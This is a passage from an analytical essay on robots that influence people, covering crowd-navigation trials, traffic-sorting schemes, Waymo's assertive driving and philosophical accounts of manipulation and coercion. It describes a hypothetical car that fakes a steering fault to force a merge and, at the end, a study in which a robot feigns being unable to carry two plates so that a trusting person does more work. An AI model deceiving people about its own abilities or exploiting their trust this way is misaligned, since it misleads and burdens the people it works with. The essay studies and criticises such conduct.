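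| How the robot planned | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicted each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Expected people to make room | 28% of 89 |
| Expected people to make room, and modelled where they were heading | 19% of 108 |
| Drove straight ahead and braked for everyone | None |

The first planner also modelled people's destinations, so that can't explain why the others did better. It tended to creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, and many of its runs failed there.

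The last planner complicates the case for influence, because it was the safest of the four even though it expected nothing of people. However, it could make no progress through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. The planners that expected cooperation could keep moving in denser crowds, and the best of them was nearly as quick as a person steering the robot by remote control, but these planners also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

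An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people moved around it. The researchers timed only the robot and did not measure how far the diners stepped aside or how long they waited, so the trials show a gain for the robot but not how much it inconvenienced the diners. The inconvenience was probably small, since people routinely step aside for each other as a courtesy.

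Influencing people is only one possible remedy for freezing. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming that people will cooperate. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address nearby pedestrians to clear a path, which at least makes the request obvious.

### Rearranging drivers to fit more cars on the road

Robots that influence drivers could in principle benefit road users who never deal with them directly. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* assumes that self-driving cars can follow each other closely in a line, called a platoon. A human driver leaves a longer gap, and so does a self-driving car following a human-driven one.

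Let $L$ be the length of a car, $h$ the long gap, $\bar{h}$ the short gap and $\alpha$ the share of cars that are self-driving. In random traffic, a short gap appears only where one self-driving car happens to follow another, which has probability $\alpha^2$. If all the self-driving cars are together, nearly every one of them has a short gap. The average length of road that each car takes up is then:

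$$\text{random order: } L + h - \alpha^2(h - \bar{h}) \qquad \text{sorted: } L + h - \alpha(h - \bar{h})$$

If 60% of cars are self-driving and $L$, $h$ and $\bar{h}$ take the paper's realistic values of 4, 30 and 11 metres, sorting cuts the space per car from 27.2 metres to 22.6. The road can then carry 20% more cars, the most that sorting can achieve with those lengths. If only 10% of cars are self-driving, the gain is about 5%. The theoretical maximum is a doubling, but that requires cars with no length and no gaps between them.

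To sort the traffic, the self-driving cars first move into their assigned lanes, relying on human drivers to brake where the gaps are small. In lanes meant only for them, each self-driving car then checks for a human driver behind it and slows down until that driver gets impatient and moves right. Finally, the self-driving cars in mixed lanes form platoons.

A 20% rise in capacity can halve the delay caused by congestion, because in a standard traffic formula that delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity. On a road at what engineers call its practical capacity, the formula adds 15% to the journey time, so halving the delay shortens the whole trip by about 7%. The saving is much larger on a jammed road.

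These results come from mathematics and a simulation of 20 cars on a two-lane road, without human participants. The simulated drivers maximised reward functions learned from people, but a real driver stuck behind a deliberately slow car might tailgate or refuse to change lanes. Extra capacity helps everyone on the road, including those who had to change lanes, but only human drivers are slowed down until they do so. The researchers measured capacity, not each driver's journey time, so it is unclear whether the displaced drivers benefit overall.

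### Sending some cars the long way round

Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, instead put the burden on the users of self-driving cars. They consider several parallel roads between the same two places. If everyone takes the quickest road, traffic settles into an equilibrium where every road in use takes equally long. The same amount of traffic can settle into a good equilibrium or a bad one, because a jammed road can carry as many cars per minute as a free-flowing road, but at a much lower speed.

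Some riders in self-driving cars might accept a slower route, perhaps in exchange for a cheaper fare. Bıyık and colleagues call these riders altruistic and describe them by the longest journey they will tolerate, as a multiple of the quickest journey time. Human drivers still choose the quickest road, so the self-driving cars influence them only by changing how busy each road is.

The main result, a fourfold fall in average delay, comes from a simulation of two residential roads, about 1.3 and 3.1 kilometres long, where half the cars were self-driving. The totals that Bıyık and colleagues report imply an average journey of roughly 495 seconds in a congested selfish equilibrium, 226 seconds in the best selfish equilibrium and 114 seconds with altruistic riders. The fall from 495 to 226 seconds therefore requires no altruism, while the further fall to 114 assumes that users of self-driving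 cars will accept a journey up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest one.

The sacrifice isn't heavy in this example, because nobody's journey gets longer. In the best selfish equilibrium, everyone takes 226 seconds, because cars fill the short road until it is no faster than the long one. In the altruistic version, about one car in seven takes the long road, still in 226 seconds, and the short road flows freely in about 90. Riders on the long road could each save more than two minutes by switching, but if too many did, the short road would jam again.

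The gain from altruism depends heavily on the road network. In a second simulation with four roads, the best selfish equilibrium cut total delay by two thirds, and altruistic riders reduced the remaining delay by only about 15%. Bıyık and colleagues model only parallel roads and don't explain how to move traffic out of a bad equilibrium. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves only for certain kinds of road network that adding altruistic drivers always helps.

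In one scheme, riders who take the long road have agreed to it and may pay less. In the other, a slow car pushes drivers out of their lane without their agreement, and nobody compensates them.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

The best-known real case is Waymo's decision to make its cars less deferential. The cars' caution had also caused trouble for other people. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reported that San Francisco officials had complained in a letter that driverless cars had interfered with traffic and public transport. During a blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at intersections where the traffic lights were out while they waited for confirmation from remote staff, causing traffic jams described in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

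Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company needed assertive cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco and that cars which are too passive become disruptive. A Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, for example, as a human driver would.

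Passengers have gained from the change, and so, presumably, have drivers who would otherwise be stuck behind a Waymo. One regular rider told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after sitting in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

The complaints come mostly from people outside the car. A man on his way to the gym told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had described the same behaviour six months earlier, noting that most human drivers do it too, although it is technically against the rules. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.

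### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Waymo has a further reason to make its cars assertive if people take advantage of cars that always give way, and there is some evidence that they do. Alhuraish and colleagues measured short gaps in front of Waymo cars, which may be one sign that drivers exploit them. Early Waymos also gave drivers an opportunity to do so by deferring at four-way stops, as Bindley described in an NPR interview. In the Caltech cafeteria, when one diner noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, the diner kept moving to stay in front of it. The researchers named this the "robot dance".

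The diner was only playing, and the gap data don't show why drivers cut in. Whatever their motives, each driver who goes first saves a few seconds and delays the passengers in the Waymo and the cars behind it. If everyone learns to do this, a car that yields could wait a very long time at a busy intersection.

This supports a limited kind of assertiveness, where the car takes its own turn rather than yielding it, but not taking someone else's turn or pulling away close behind a pedestrian who has the right of way. All three count as "assertive", but a company could program the first without the other two.

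### Violations, regulators and crash data

Waymo has faced several regulatory actions since the change. By December 2025, it had received 20 citations in Austin, Texas, for passing stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused. It recalled its software that month. On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

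California had no way to ticket a driverless car until 1 July 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles began issuing notices of noncompliance to the companies. On 11 November the department banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways after three drove into a closed construction area and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

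The known causes of these incidents are mostly software faults and mistakes rather than assertive driving. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had traced the school bus incidents partly to a software fault. In one case in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to federal findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A June 2026 recall followed failures to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Assertive driving may make such errors more dangerous, but none of these reports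 shows that it caused them.

Waymo's overall crash record is its strongest defence. In December 2025, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. By November 2026, the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. But Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question remains open.

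Even if the figures are right, they don't isolate the effect of assertiveness, because they compare Waymo cars with human drivers rather than assertive Waymos with deferential ones on the same streets. Waymo also changed much else in its software over this period and expanded to new cities, so we can't tell whether assertiveness contributed to the rise from 91% to 95%. Crash counts also leave out most of what people complain about, such as having to brake, losing a turn or being startled on a crossing.

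A better test would be to introduce the assertive software in some districts before others, then compare how often pedestrians hesitate and how hard nearby drivers brake. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking. That may help, but reports about the robot's own braking still wouldn't cover human drivers who brake because of the robot.

### Who should adapt to whom?

Waymo responded to mixed traffic by making its cars drive more like people. In *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers*, first published in 2018, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids question whether that should be the default. They argue that self-driving cars and human drivers behave differently and form expectations about each other in different ways, which can cause crashes even when each would be safe among its own kind. For example, a self-driving car may strictly follow a rule that human drivers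 expect it to bend.

Making the cars drive more like people would reduce such mismatches, but Nyholm and Smids point out that people often drive badly, and that a robot should not speed just to fit in. They therefore want engineers and lawmakers to consider making human driving more like robotic driving as well, for instance with technology that limits a car's speed. They also suggest that in some situations people and machines may do best by sharing the driving.

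A driver imposes a risk on everyone near her, and a safer alternative makes that risk harder to justify. I think this is a strong argument for speed limiters, even though they restrict her freedom and she didn't ask for robots on her road, because a driver who speeds has a reason to slow down whether or not robots are present. The argument seems weak when applied to courtesy at crossings. A pedestrian who takes her time endangers nobody, and it is hard to see why she should hurry to keep a robot on schedule.

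### Total benefit and its distribution

Suppose an assertive Waymo saves 30 seconds each for its passenger and two drivers behind it, but delays ten pedestrians by three seconds each. The net saving is one minute, but every pedestrian has lost time, and adding up the seconds can't settle whether that is fair.

One defence is that the same people gain and lose at different times. Someone who waits for a Waymo to pass in the morning may ride in one that evening, and over a year the small losses and gains could cancel out. Human drivers tolerate each other's impatience for roughly the same reason. The defence is weaker for people who never use the service because they can't afford it, don't want it or live where it doesn't run. They lose time waiting for other people's cars and don't gain any back as passengers.

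The same split appears in disputes unrelated to influence. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) praises the cars' convenience for a busy parent, but also describes Santa Monica residents who complain of beeping and humming at all hours from charging stations near their homes. The city and Waymo are suing each other.

If Waymo's safety figures are right, pedestrians share in one large benefit, since they are less likely to be hit. But a car that waits until they reach the kerb would also give them that benefit. Waymo has a commercial reason to limit delays for its passengers, who can take an Uber instead, but much less reason to limit delays for pedestrians unless regulators require it or its engineers give courtesy a weight in the car's objective.

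## When does influence become manipulation?

An assertive Waymo that makes a pedestrian wait three seconds may be treating her unfairly without manipulating her. Manipulation wrongs a person through how it influences their decisions, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence do this. They developed their accounts mostly for dealings between people, such as guilt trips, sales talk and Iago's lies to Othello. Comparing cases that differ only in the method of influence makes it easier to see what each account implies for a robot.

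### Three ways to merge

Imagine a robot car that has to move into the next lane, where a driver is coming up from behind and there is no gap. The car could get in by any of these methods:

- It signals and edges over the line, and she brakes to avoid hitting it.
- It swerves about as if its steering had failed. She drops back in alarm, and it moves into the space.
- It pulls half across the line in front of her and slows to a crawl, moving over whenever she tries to pass, until she gives up and lets it in.

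We can call these the signalling car, the feigning car and the blocking car. Each gets the lane because the driver slows down, so all three influence her in the engineers' sense.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The weakness may be a private fear or a common bias, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it, even if they tried to work out what was affecting them.

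This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades us offers reasons, and someone who coerces us limits our options, but in both cases we usually know what they are doing. We can take a known influence into account when we decide, and afterwards we can explain why we acted as we did. A hidden influence prevents both, which is why people feel tricked when they discover it.

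The feigning car fits the definition well because Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and the driver cannot tell a fake steering fault from a real one. The signalling car and the blocking car, by contrast, act openly.

A hidden aim is a harder case. In one test by Sadigh and colleagues, the robot merged in front of people because its reward function favoured slowing them down, though a driver would probably have assumed it was just changing lanes. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. On that view, the robot's merge might be manipulation, while an identical merge by a car that needed the lane would not. But the driver has an equally good reason to brake in both cases, so the hidden aim seems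 to wrong her less than a faked fault would.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his counterexamples comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing this will make her feel guilty. The tactic may be obvious to Janice, but she cancels the trip anyway.

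Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. They say a person who does it often is manipulative, but has not strictly manipulated anyone who sees through it. This reply doesn't fit Janice, because her father's guilt-tripping works on her even though she sees it. Klenk adds that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend on what the victim notices. If Janice realised halfway through the weekend what her father was doing, he would no longer count as manipulating her, even if he kept behaving the same way. The requirement could also encourage governments to train people to spot manipulation when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

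### Reason, trickery and pressure

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This is attractive because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so it presumably works some other way. Noggle shows how hard it is to turn this idea into a definition. Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but not guilt trips, which the victim thinks about a great deal. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes graphic images of the harm that smoking does, and even dressing smartly for a job interview.

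None of the three cars bypasses the driver's reason, unless she brakes by reflex. The feigning car depends on her concluding that a swerving car is dangerous. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators typically turn people's ability to respond to reasons against them. The driver reasons well from false evidence, so she acts on a reason that doesn't exist.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief about his wife and unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account, in a version where the manipulator must think that the victim's state of mind violates some norm. That version is hard to apply to robots, because a motion planner has no beliefs about norms. Other versions require only that the belief or emotion is faulty, and these apply easily to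 the feigning car, which causes a false belief and needless alarm.

Manipulation doesn't always involve trickery. A teenager can nag for a new phone without hiding anything or misleading anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King therefore count some kinds of pressure as manipulation. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor's influence lies somewhere between persuasion and coercion. The blocking car's influence does too, if it delays the driver without endangering her.

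Pressure cannot explain every case of manipulation either, since a conjuror's misdirection involves none. Some pressure also seems fair. A customer who says she will go elsewhere unless the price comes down puts pressure on the seller without manipulating him.

In 2025, Noggle proposed that trickery and manipulative pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. On this account, the signalling car does not manipulate the driver, because braking is what she should do. The blocking car is a less clear case, because it depends on why the driver gives up. If letting the car in is now her quickest way home, she makes no mistake. But she does make a mistake if she thinks she ought to hold out and gives up only because the car has worn her down.

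### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates someone when two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get the other person to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. They disregard whether that method shows the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The carelessness is in the method of influence. A father may care very much whether his child has good reason to wear a coat, and still use whatever trick gets the coat on fastest.

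This account covers both hidden and open manipulation. However, it applies very widely, including to the many sellers who don't care whether their pitch helps buyers see their reasons for buying. Klenk accepts this and uses "manipulation" without implying that it is always wrong, so carelessness alone doesn't show that a robot has wronged anyone.

For technology, Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would still have chosen a method if it had not revealed reasons to the user. The nested optimisation does badly on this test because it ranks the car's possible plans by score, and the driver enters the calculation only through her predicted motion. If swerving had scored higher than signalling, and no rule forbade it, the planner would have chosen to swerve. The signalling car is therefore careless unless its designers made it signal because signalling informs people. This means two cars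 could make the same manoeuvre and be judged differently, which seems odd given that the driver's experience is the same in both cases. But the judgement is useful for assessing the planner, because it indicates what the car might do next time.

Klenk also wondered whether machines could avoid manipulating people. He wrote in 2021 that most AI systems could not understand causality, let alone what a reason is. Language models have since made that premise doubtful, but it still applies to a planner that represents the driver only by her predicted motion.

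### Whose interests the influence serves

*Responsible Personalisation* defines manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives, rather than what the user would want on reflection. Influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and lets the user make an informed choice to refuse.

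This test is attractive because it can separate cases that use the same technique. A rehabilitation robot might praise a patient to get them through a difficult exercise, or to keep them on easy exercises because comfortable patients keep using the robot. Only the second use looks manipulative. The test also shows why a company can't rely on its usual measures of success. A carmaker that recorded only how often other drivers made room might rate the feigning car as its best product.

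Serving someone's interests doesn't rule out manipulation, however. Noggle imagines a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner, after she has decided for herself to leave. He may be justified, but it would still have been better to help her in some other way. Self-interest also isn't enough to make influence manipulative. A driver who winds down the window and asks to be let in is acting for their own benefit but isn't manipulating anyone. The definition allows for this because it also requires the influence to exploit how people think or feel.

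The definition is also hard to apply on the road because it concerns a robot's user. The user there is the passenger, who gains from all three merges, while the person influenced is a stranger in another car. The test is useful in this case only if it covers the stranger's interests.

### Manipulation without human intentions

Several of these accounts refer to what the manipulator intends, and a car has no intentions in the human sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by describing four properties that a definition of manipulation by AI might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It points out problems with each and does not combine them into a definition.

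An AI system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to look for incentives to influence people is to diagram causes and effects and check for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person. A planner that computes a car's actions while driving has the same sort of path. The car moves over, a driver in another car brakes, and the first car's score goes up. A planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle cannot act on this incentive, because it predicts no response from her.

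Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, warn that when a robot has a preference about human behaviour, some interactions risk becoming manipulative. But such a preference is often harmless. As Carroll and colleagues observe, a program that teaches mathematics has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and would be useless without one.

Intent, in their sense, requires no mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. They cite a more detailed test by Hal Ashton, which the signalling car passes easily:

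- It had alternatives, since it could have waited.
- It can observe whether the driver brakes.
- It predicted that moving over would make her brake.
- Her braking raises its score.

Carroll and colleagues note that such tests are hard to apply to language models because researchers cannot easily inspect how these models represent the world. The merging planner is much easier to test because its model of human behaviour and its reward function are written down. If a car creeps forward only because a programmer wrote a rule for it, the intent is the programmer's. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for a system's behaviour either way.

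Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change her. They think that manipulation probably requires it, but find it hard to say which kinds of ignorance count. The driver can see the signalling car, but she doesn't know that it predicted her braking with a model fitted to somebody else's driving. If that counts as covert, so does almost everything a self-driving car does near people. It seems more sensible to ask whether she would be wrong about why she braked. She would be wrong in the case of the feigning car, because she would think she braked because of a steering fault.

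Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm on which an action harms someone if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. In the earlier merging example, the driver did slightly worse when she yielded to the car than when it waited, so the merge harmed her a little. But the result depends on what would have happened without the merge. If the car would otherwise have stopped and blocked the road, letting it in might have left her better off.

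The three cars differ in covertness and harm but not in incentives or intent, since each one plans to slow the driver down to get the lane. A regulator who inspected only the reward function might therefore approve a car that fakes faults.

Another approach starts from the person affected rather than the machine's intentions. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He says Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been a cyborg. On this view, the driver can complain about the faked fault without a theory of machine minds. But to apply the idea to the signalling car, we must first decide whether the merge was unjust, which is the point in dispute.

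### What the accounts say about the three cars

| Is it manipulation? | Signalling car | Feigning car | Blocking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | Only if she brakes by reflex | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No, the pressure is too strong | No, it works by deceit | Yes |
| Carelessness | Depends why it signals | Yes | Yes |
| Interests | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it exploits her frustration |

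The feigning car is the clearest case of manipulation. The two accounts that don't plainly cover it also have the most trouble with deception in general. The accounts differ on the blocking car, largely because it changes the driver's situation but not her beliefs.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that can be manipulation. Noggle recounts Joel Rudinow's example of a man who pretends to be suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated them both, although he changed only the officer's beliefs. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word for some of the cases where one person tampers with another's thinking. If she is right, the blocking car doesn't manipulate drivers, though they may still have a serious complaint against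 it.

Another response is to give up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book Noggle discusses, argues that to call something manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. The comparison is more apt when the influence has certain features, such as concealment, exploiting weaknesses or producing effects the person doesn't want. The robot's planner handles the driver's response much like the physics of the road, so the comparison has some force for all three cars. The feigning car also has nearly all of Cohen's other features, while the signalling car has few of them.

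Whether manipulation reduces autonomy is a separate question. Susser and colleagues regard the threat to autonomy as its deepest harm, but Sarah Buss argues that a manipulator normally relies on the victim to make her own choice. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), hold that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence beyond the manipulation itself. A single faked fault spoils one of the driver's decisions but doesn't damage her ability to decide. If cars faked faults all the time, she could no longer trust what she saw on the road and would find it much harder to act on good reasons.

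### When it is dangerous to refuse

The signalling car does not deceive the driver, who understands what it is doing and has an excellent reason to brake. But it gets her to brake by making it dangerous to do anything else, so if it wrongs her, it does so through coercion.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This is a little too simple, because a parent who gives in to open nagging may not assent in any meaningful sense, but the child hasn't coerced them. Carroll and colleagues also cite a stricter definition by Allen Wood, in which a coercer leaves someone with only one acceptable choice. This kind of coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact and relies on them to choose sensibly.

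The scores in the merging example have this structure. Before the car moves over, the driver can hold her speed and score 0. Afterwards, she must choose between −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash. The planner has removed her best option and relies on her to pick the better of the two that remain. An offer, such as paying her to make room, would have added an option.

Philosophers usually analyse coercion in terms of threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion summarises Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis. Roughly, A coerces B if A credibly announces that they will make an action worse for B, and B refrains from it partly for that reason. The signalling car comes close to this. Its indicator and its drift towards the line signal that it is moving in and that there will be a collision if the other driver holds her speed. The car may not follow through, since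 a crash would also take 10 points off its own score and it would replan if she didn't brake, but she can't safely test this.

If the car moved over without signalling, Nozick's analysis would no longer fit, because the car would announce nothing. Yet the driver would be no freer to refuse. Kiener's *Coercion* describes the general idea of coercion more broadly, as arranging a person's situation so that they must act in a certain way to avoid harm, which covers the merge with or without a signal. Kiener distinguishes this from physical coercion, such as imprisonment, which works through force. The blocking car combines elements of both, because it physically stops the driver from passing but leaves her to decide when to give up.

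The signalling car is more coercive when it leaves the driver less room. Suppose she is travelling at 30 metres per second and the car at 25, and she takes one second to react.

| Distance ahead when the car enters | Time to a collision if neither reacts | Braking she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 4 seconds | 0.8 m/s² |
| 10 metres | 2 seconds | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 metres | 1 second | Too late to brake |

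At 20 metres, she needs to do little more than ease off the accelerator. If she doesn't slow down, the car has time to detect this and pull back. At 5 metres, she reaches the car just as she starts to brake, so her decision makes no difference.

When a car signals from its own lane and waits, it gives the driver in the next lane a reason to let it in. This is persuasion, because she can weigh the reason and reject it. The manoeuvre becomes coercive as the car moves across, roughly at the point where it can't or won't back out if she refuses.

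### How ordinary merging differs

Human drivers squeeze into gaps every day, and few people would call it coercion. One way to explain this is to compare the other driver's position with a baseline. Kiener sets out two, which Nozick used to tell threats from offers. The statistical baseline is what normally happens, and the moral baseline is what morally ought to happen. In heavy traffic, somebody normally squeezes in, so a driver who loses a car's length is no worse off than the statistical baseline.

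But common practice can't settle the matter. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, and one day promises not to if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. The merging car's case similarly depends on whether the driver owes it the space. Where a lane ends and drivers take turns, she owes it the space if its turn has come, so her moral baseline is already −1 and the merge takes nothing from her. She doesn't owe it the space if it has driven past a queue to save its passenger a minute.

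Some philosophers count only illegitimate pressure as coercion, so they would say the rightful merge isn't coercion. Others would call it justified coercion, like a police officer's order to drop a gun. Both groups have to ask who was entitled to the space. A human who jumps the queue and forces a way in wrongs the driver just as a robot would.

The robot can still have less to lose than the human. In a theory that Kiener attributes to Scott Anderson, coercion involves using a significant difference in power to limit what someone else can do. A human who forces their way into a lane risks being hurt in a crash, and the driver behind knows it. An empty robot car risks only damage to itself, unless its designers also make it count the harm to others. If the car in the earlier example lost only 3 points in a crash instead of 10, while the driver still lost 10, the car would merge whenever the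 chance that the driver was distracted was below 40%, instead of 17%.

A company can also use a software update to change overnight how thousands of cars merge, whereas one impatient motorist has little effect on what other people expect. If those cars all forced their way in, drivers would come to expect it within a few months. Each merge would then look harmless by the statistical baseline, even though the company's obligations to those drivers would not have changed.

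## How does the robot's model of a person affect whether it manipulates them?

When a car moves into a driver's lane and she brakes, she understands what she is reacting to. A robot can also get people to act by leading them to a false conclusion about the robot itself. Losey and Sadigh (2019) showed in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* that whether a robot misleads people in this way can depend on how its planner models them, even if its reward function stays the same.

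In one example, someone setting a table asks a robot to bring two plates from the kitchen, and it comes back with one. The person assumes that the robot is doing its best, concludes that it has trouble carrying two, and fetches the other plate. The robot could have carried both, but it brought one because its planner predicted that the person would draw this conclusion.

### Four models of a person who doesn't know the robot's objective

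The merging car's planner had to estimate what the driver wanted, and it assumed that she could foresee what the car would do. Losey and Sadigh reverse this. Their robot knows its own objective and the person's, while the person knows only their own and has to work out the robot's from its actions. Write $\theta$ for the robot's objective, which in the plate example is how much the robot dislikes carrying. The planner can make one of four assumptions:

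- The person already knows $\theta$. The two then settle into an equilibrium, as in the merging example. Losey and Sadigh call this robot conservative, because it never tries to exploit the person's uncertainty.
- The robot can teach the person any objective it likes. This optimistic robot picks the most convenient value of $\theta$ and expects the person to act on it.
- The person is fully rational. They don't know $\theta$, but they realise that the robot knows this and may be choosing its actions with their uncertainty in mind.
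- The person is trusting. They learn about $\theta$ from the robot's actions, but assume that the robot is acting just as it would if they already knew its objective.

The rational and trusting models differ in a single term:

$$u_H^{\text{rational}} = \arg\max_{u_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R_H(x_0, u_R^{\text{strategic}}(\theta), u_H)\big]$$

$$u_H^{\text{trusting}} = \arg\max_{u_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R_H(x_0, u_R^{\text{open}}(\theta), u_H)\big]$$

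Here $b$ is the person's belief about $\theta$. The plan $u_R^{\text{open}}(\theta)$ is what a robot with objective $\theta$ would do if the person knew $\theta$, and $u_R^{\text{strategic}}(\theta)$ is what it would do knowing that the person doesn't. Both people maximise their own expected reward, and the trusting person's only mistake is in how they model the robot.

"Trust" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A person can dislike a robot, or think it clumsy, and still trust it in this sense, as long as it doesn't occur to them that the robot is acting to influence them.

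Losey and Sadigh propose the trusting model because real people are not fully rational. A rational person has to think about a robot that is thinking about them thinking about it, and so on without end. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes a study by Camerer and colleagues that fitted a model of such reasoning to a large collection of games and found that people go about 1.5 levels deep on average. An agent that reasons one level deeper than a person can exploit that limit. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) treats the ability to take another's perspective as key to deception, and proposes that shallower reasoners protect themselves by watching for behaviour that doesn't match their expectations.

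### The plate game

Losey and Sadigh turn the example into a two-round game. In each round, the robot and the person can each bring up to two plates, but they can't both carry in the same round. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table, minus their own effort. The effort of bringing $u$ plates in a round is $0.2u^2$ for the robot and $0.25u^2$ for the person, so carrying is slightly easier for the robot.

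If the person knows the robot's objective, the robot brings two plates in each round. Its effort comes to 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 1.6, so it scores 2.4, and the person scores 4 without carrying any plates. The game also has equilibria where the person carries plates, but Losey and Sadigh assume that the two play this one.

With a trusting person, the robot can do better by bringing one plate. A robot with a known objective would bring a second plate in the same round only if the extra point exceeded the extra effort. Effort rises from $\theta$ for one plate to $4\theta$ for two, so that robot would bring two plates if $\theta$ is below 1/3, one if $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 1, and none if $\theta$ is above 1. A trusting person who sees a single plate therefore concludes that $\theta$ lies between 1/3 and 1. If they initially thought every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their average estimate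 is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. In the second round they bring two plates, and the robot brings none.

| How the planner models the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Can be taught any objective | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, all costs equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
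| Rational, low costs much likelier | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot feigns a limit, it gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four. The trick moves work to the person, who finds it harder, and leaves some of it undone, so it doesn't divide the work more efficiently.

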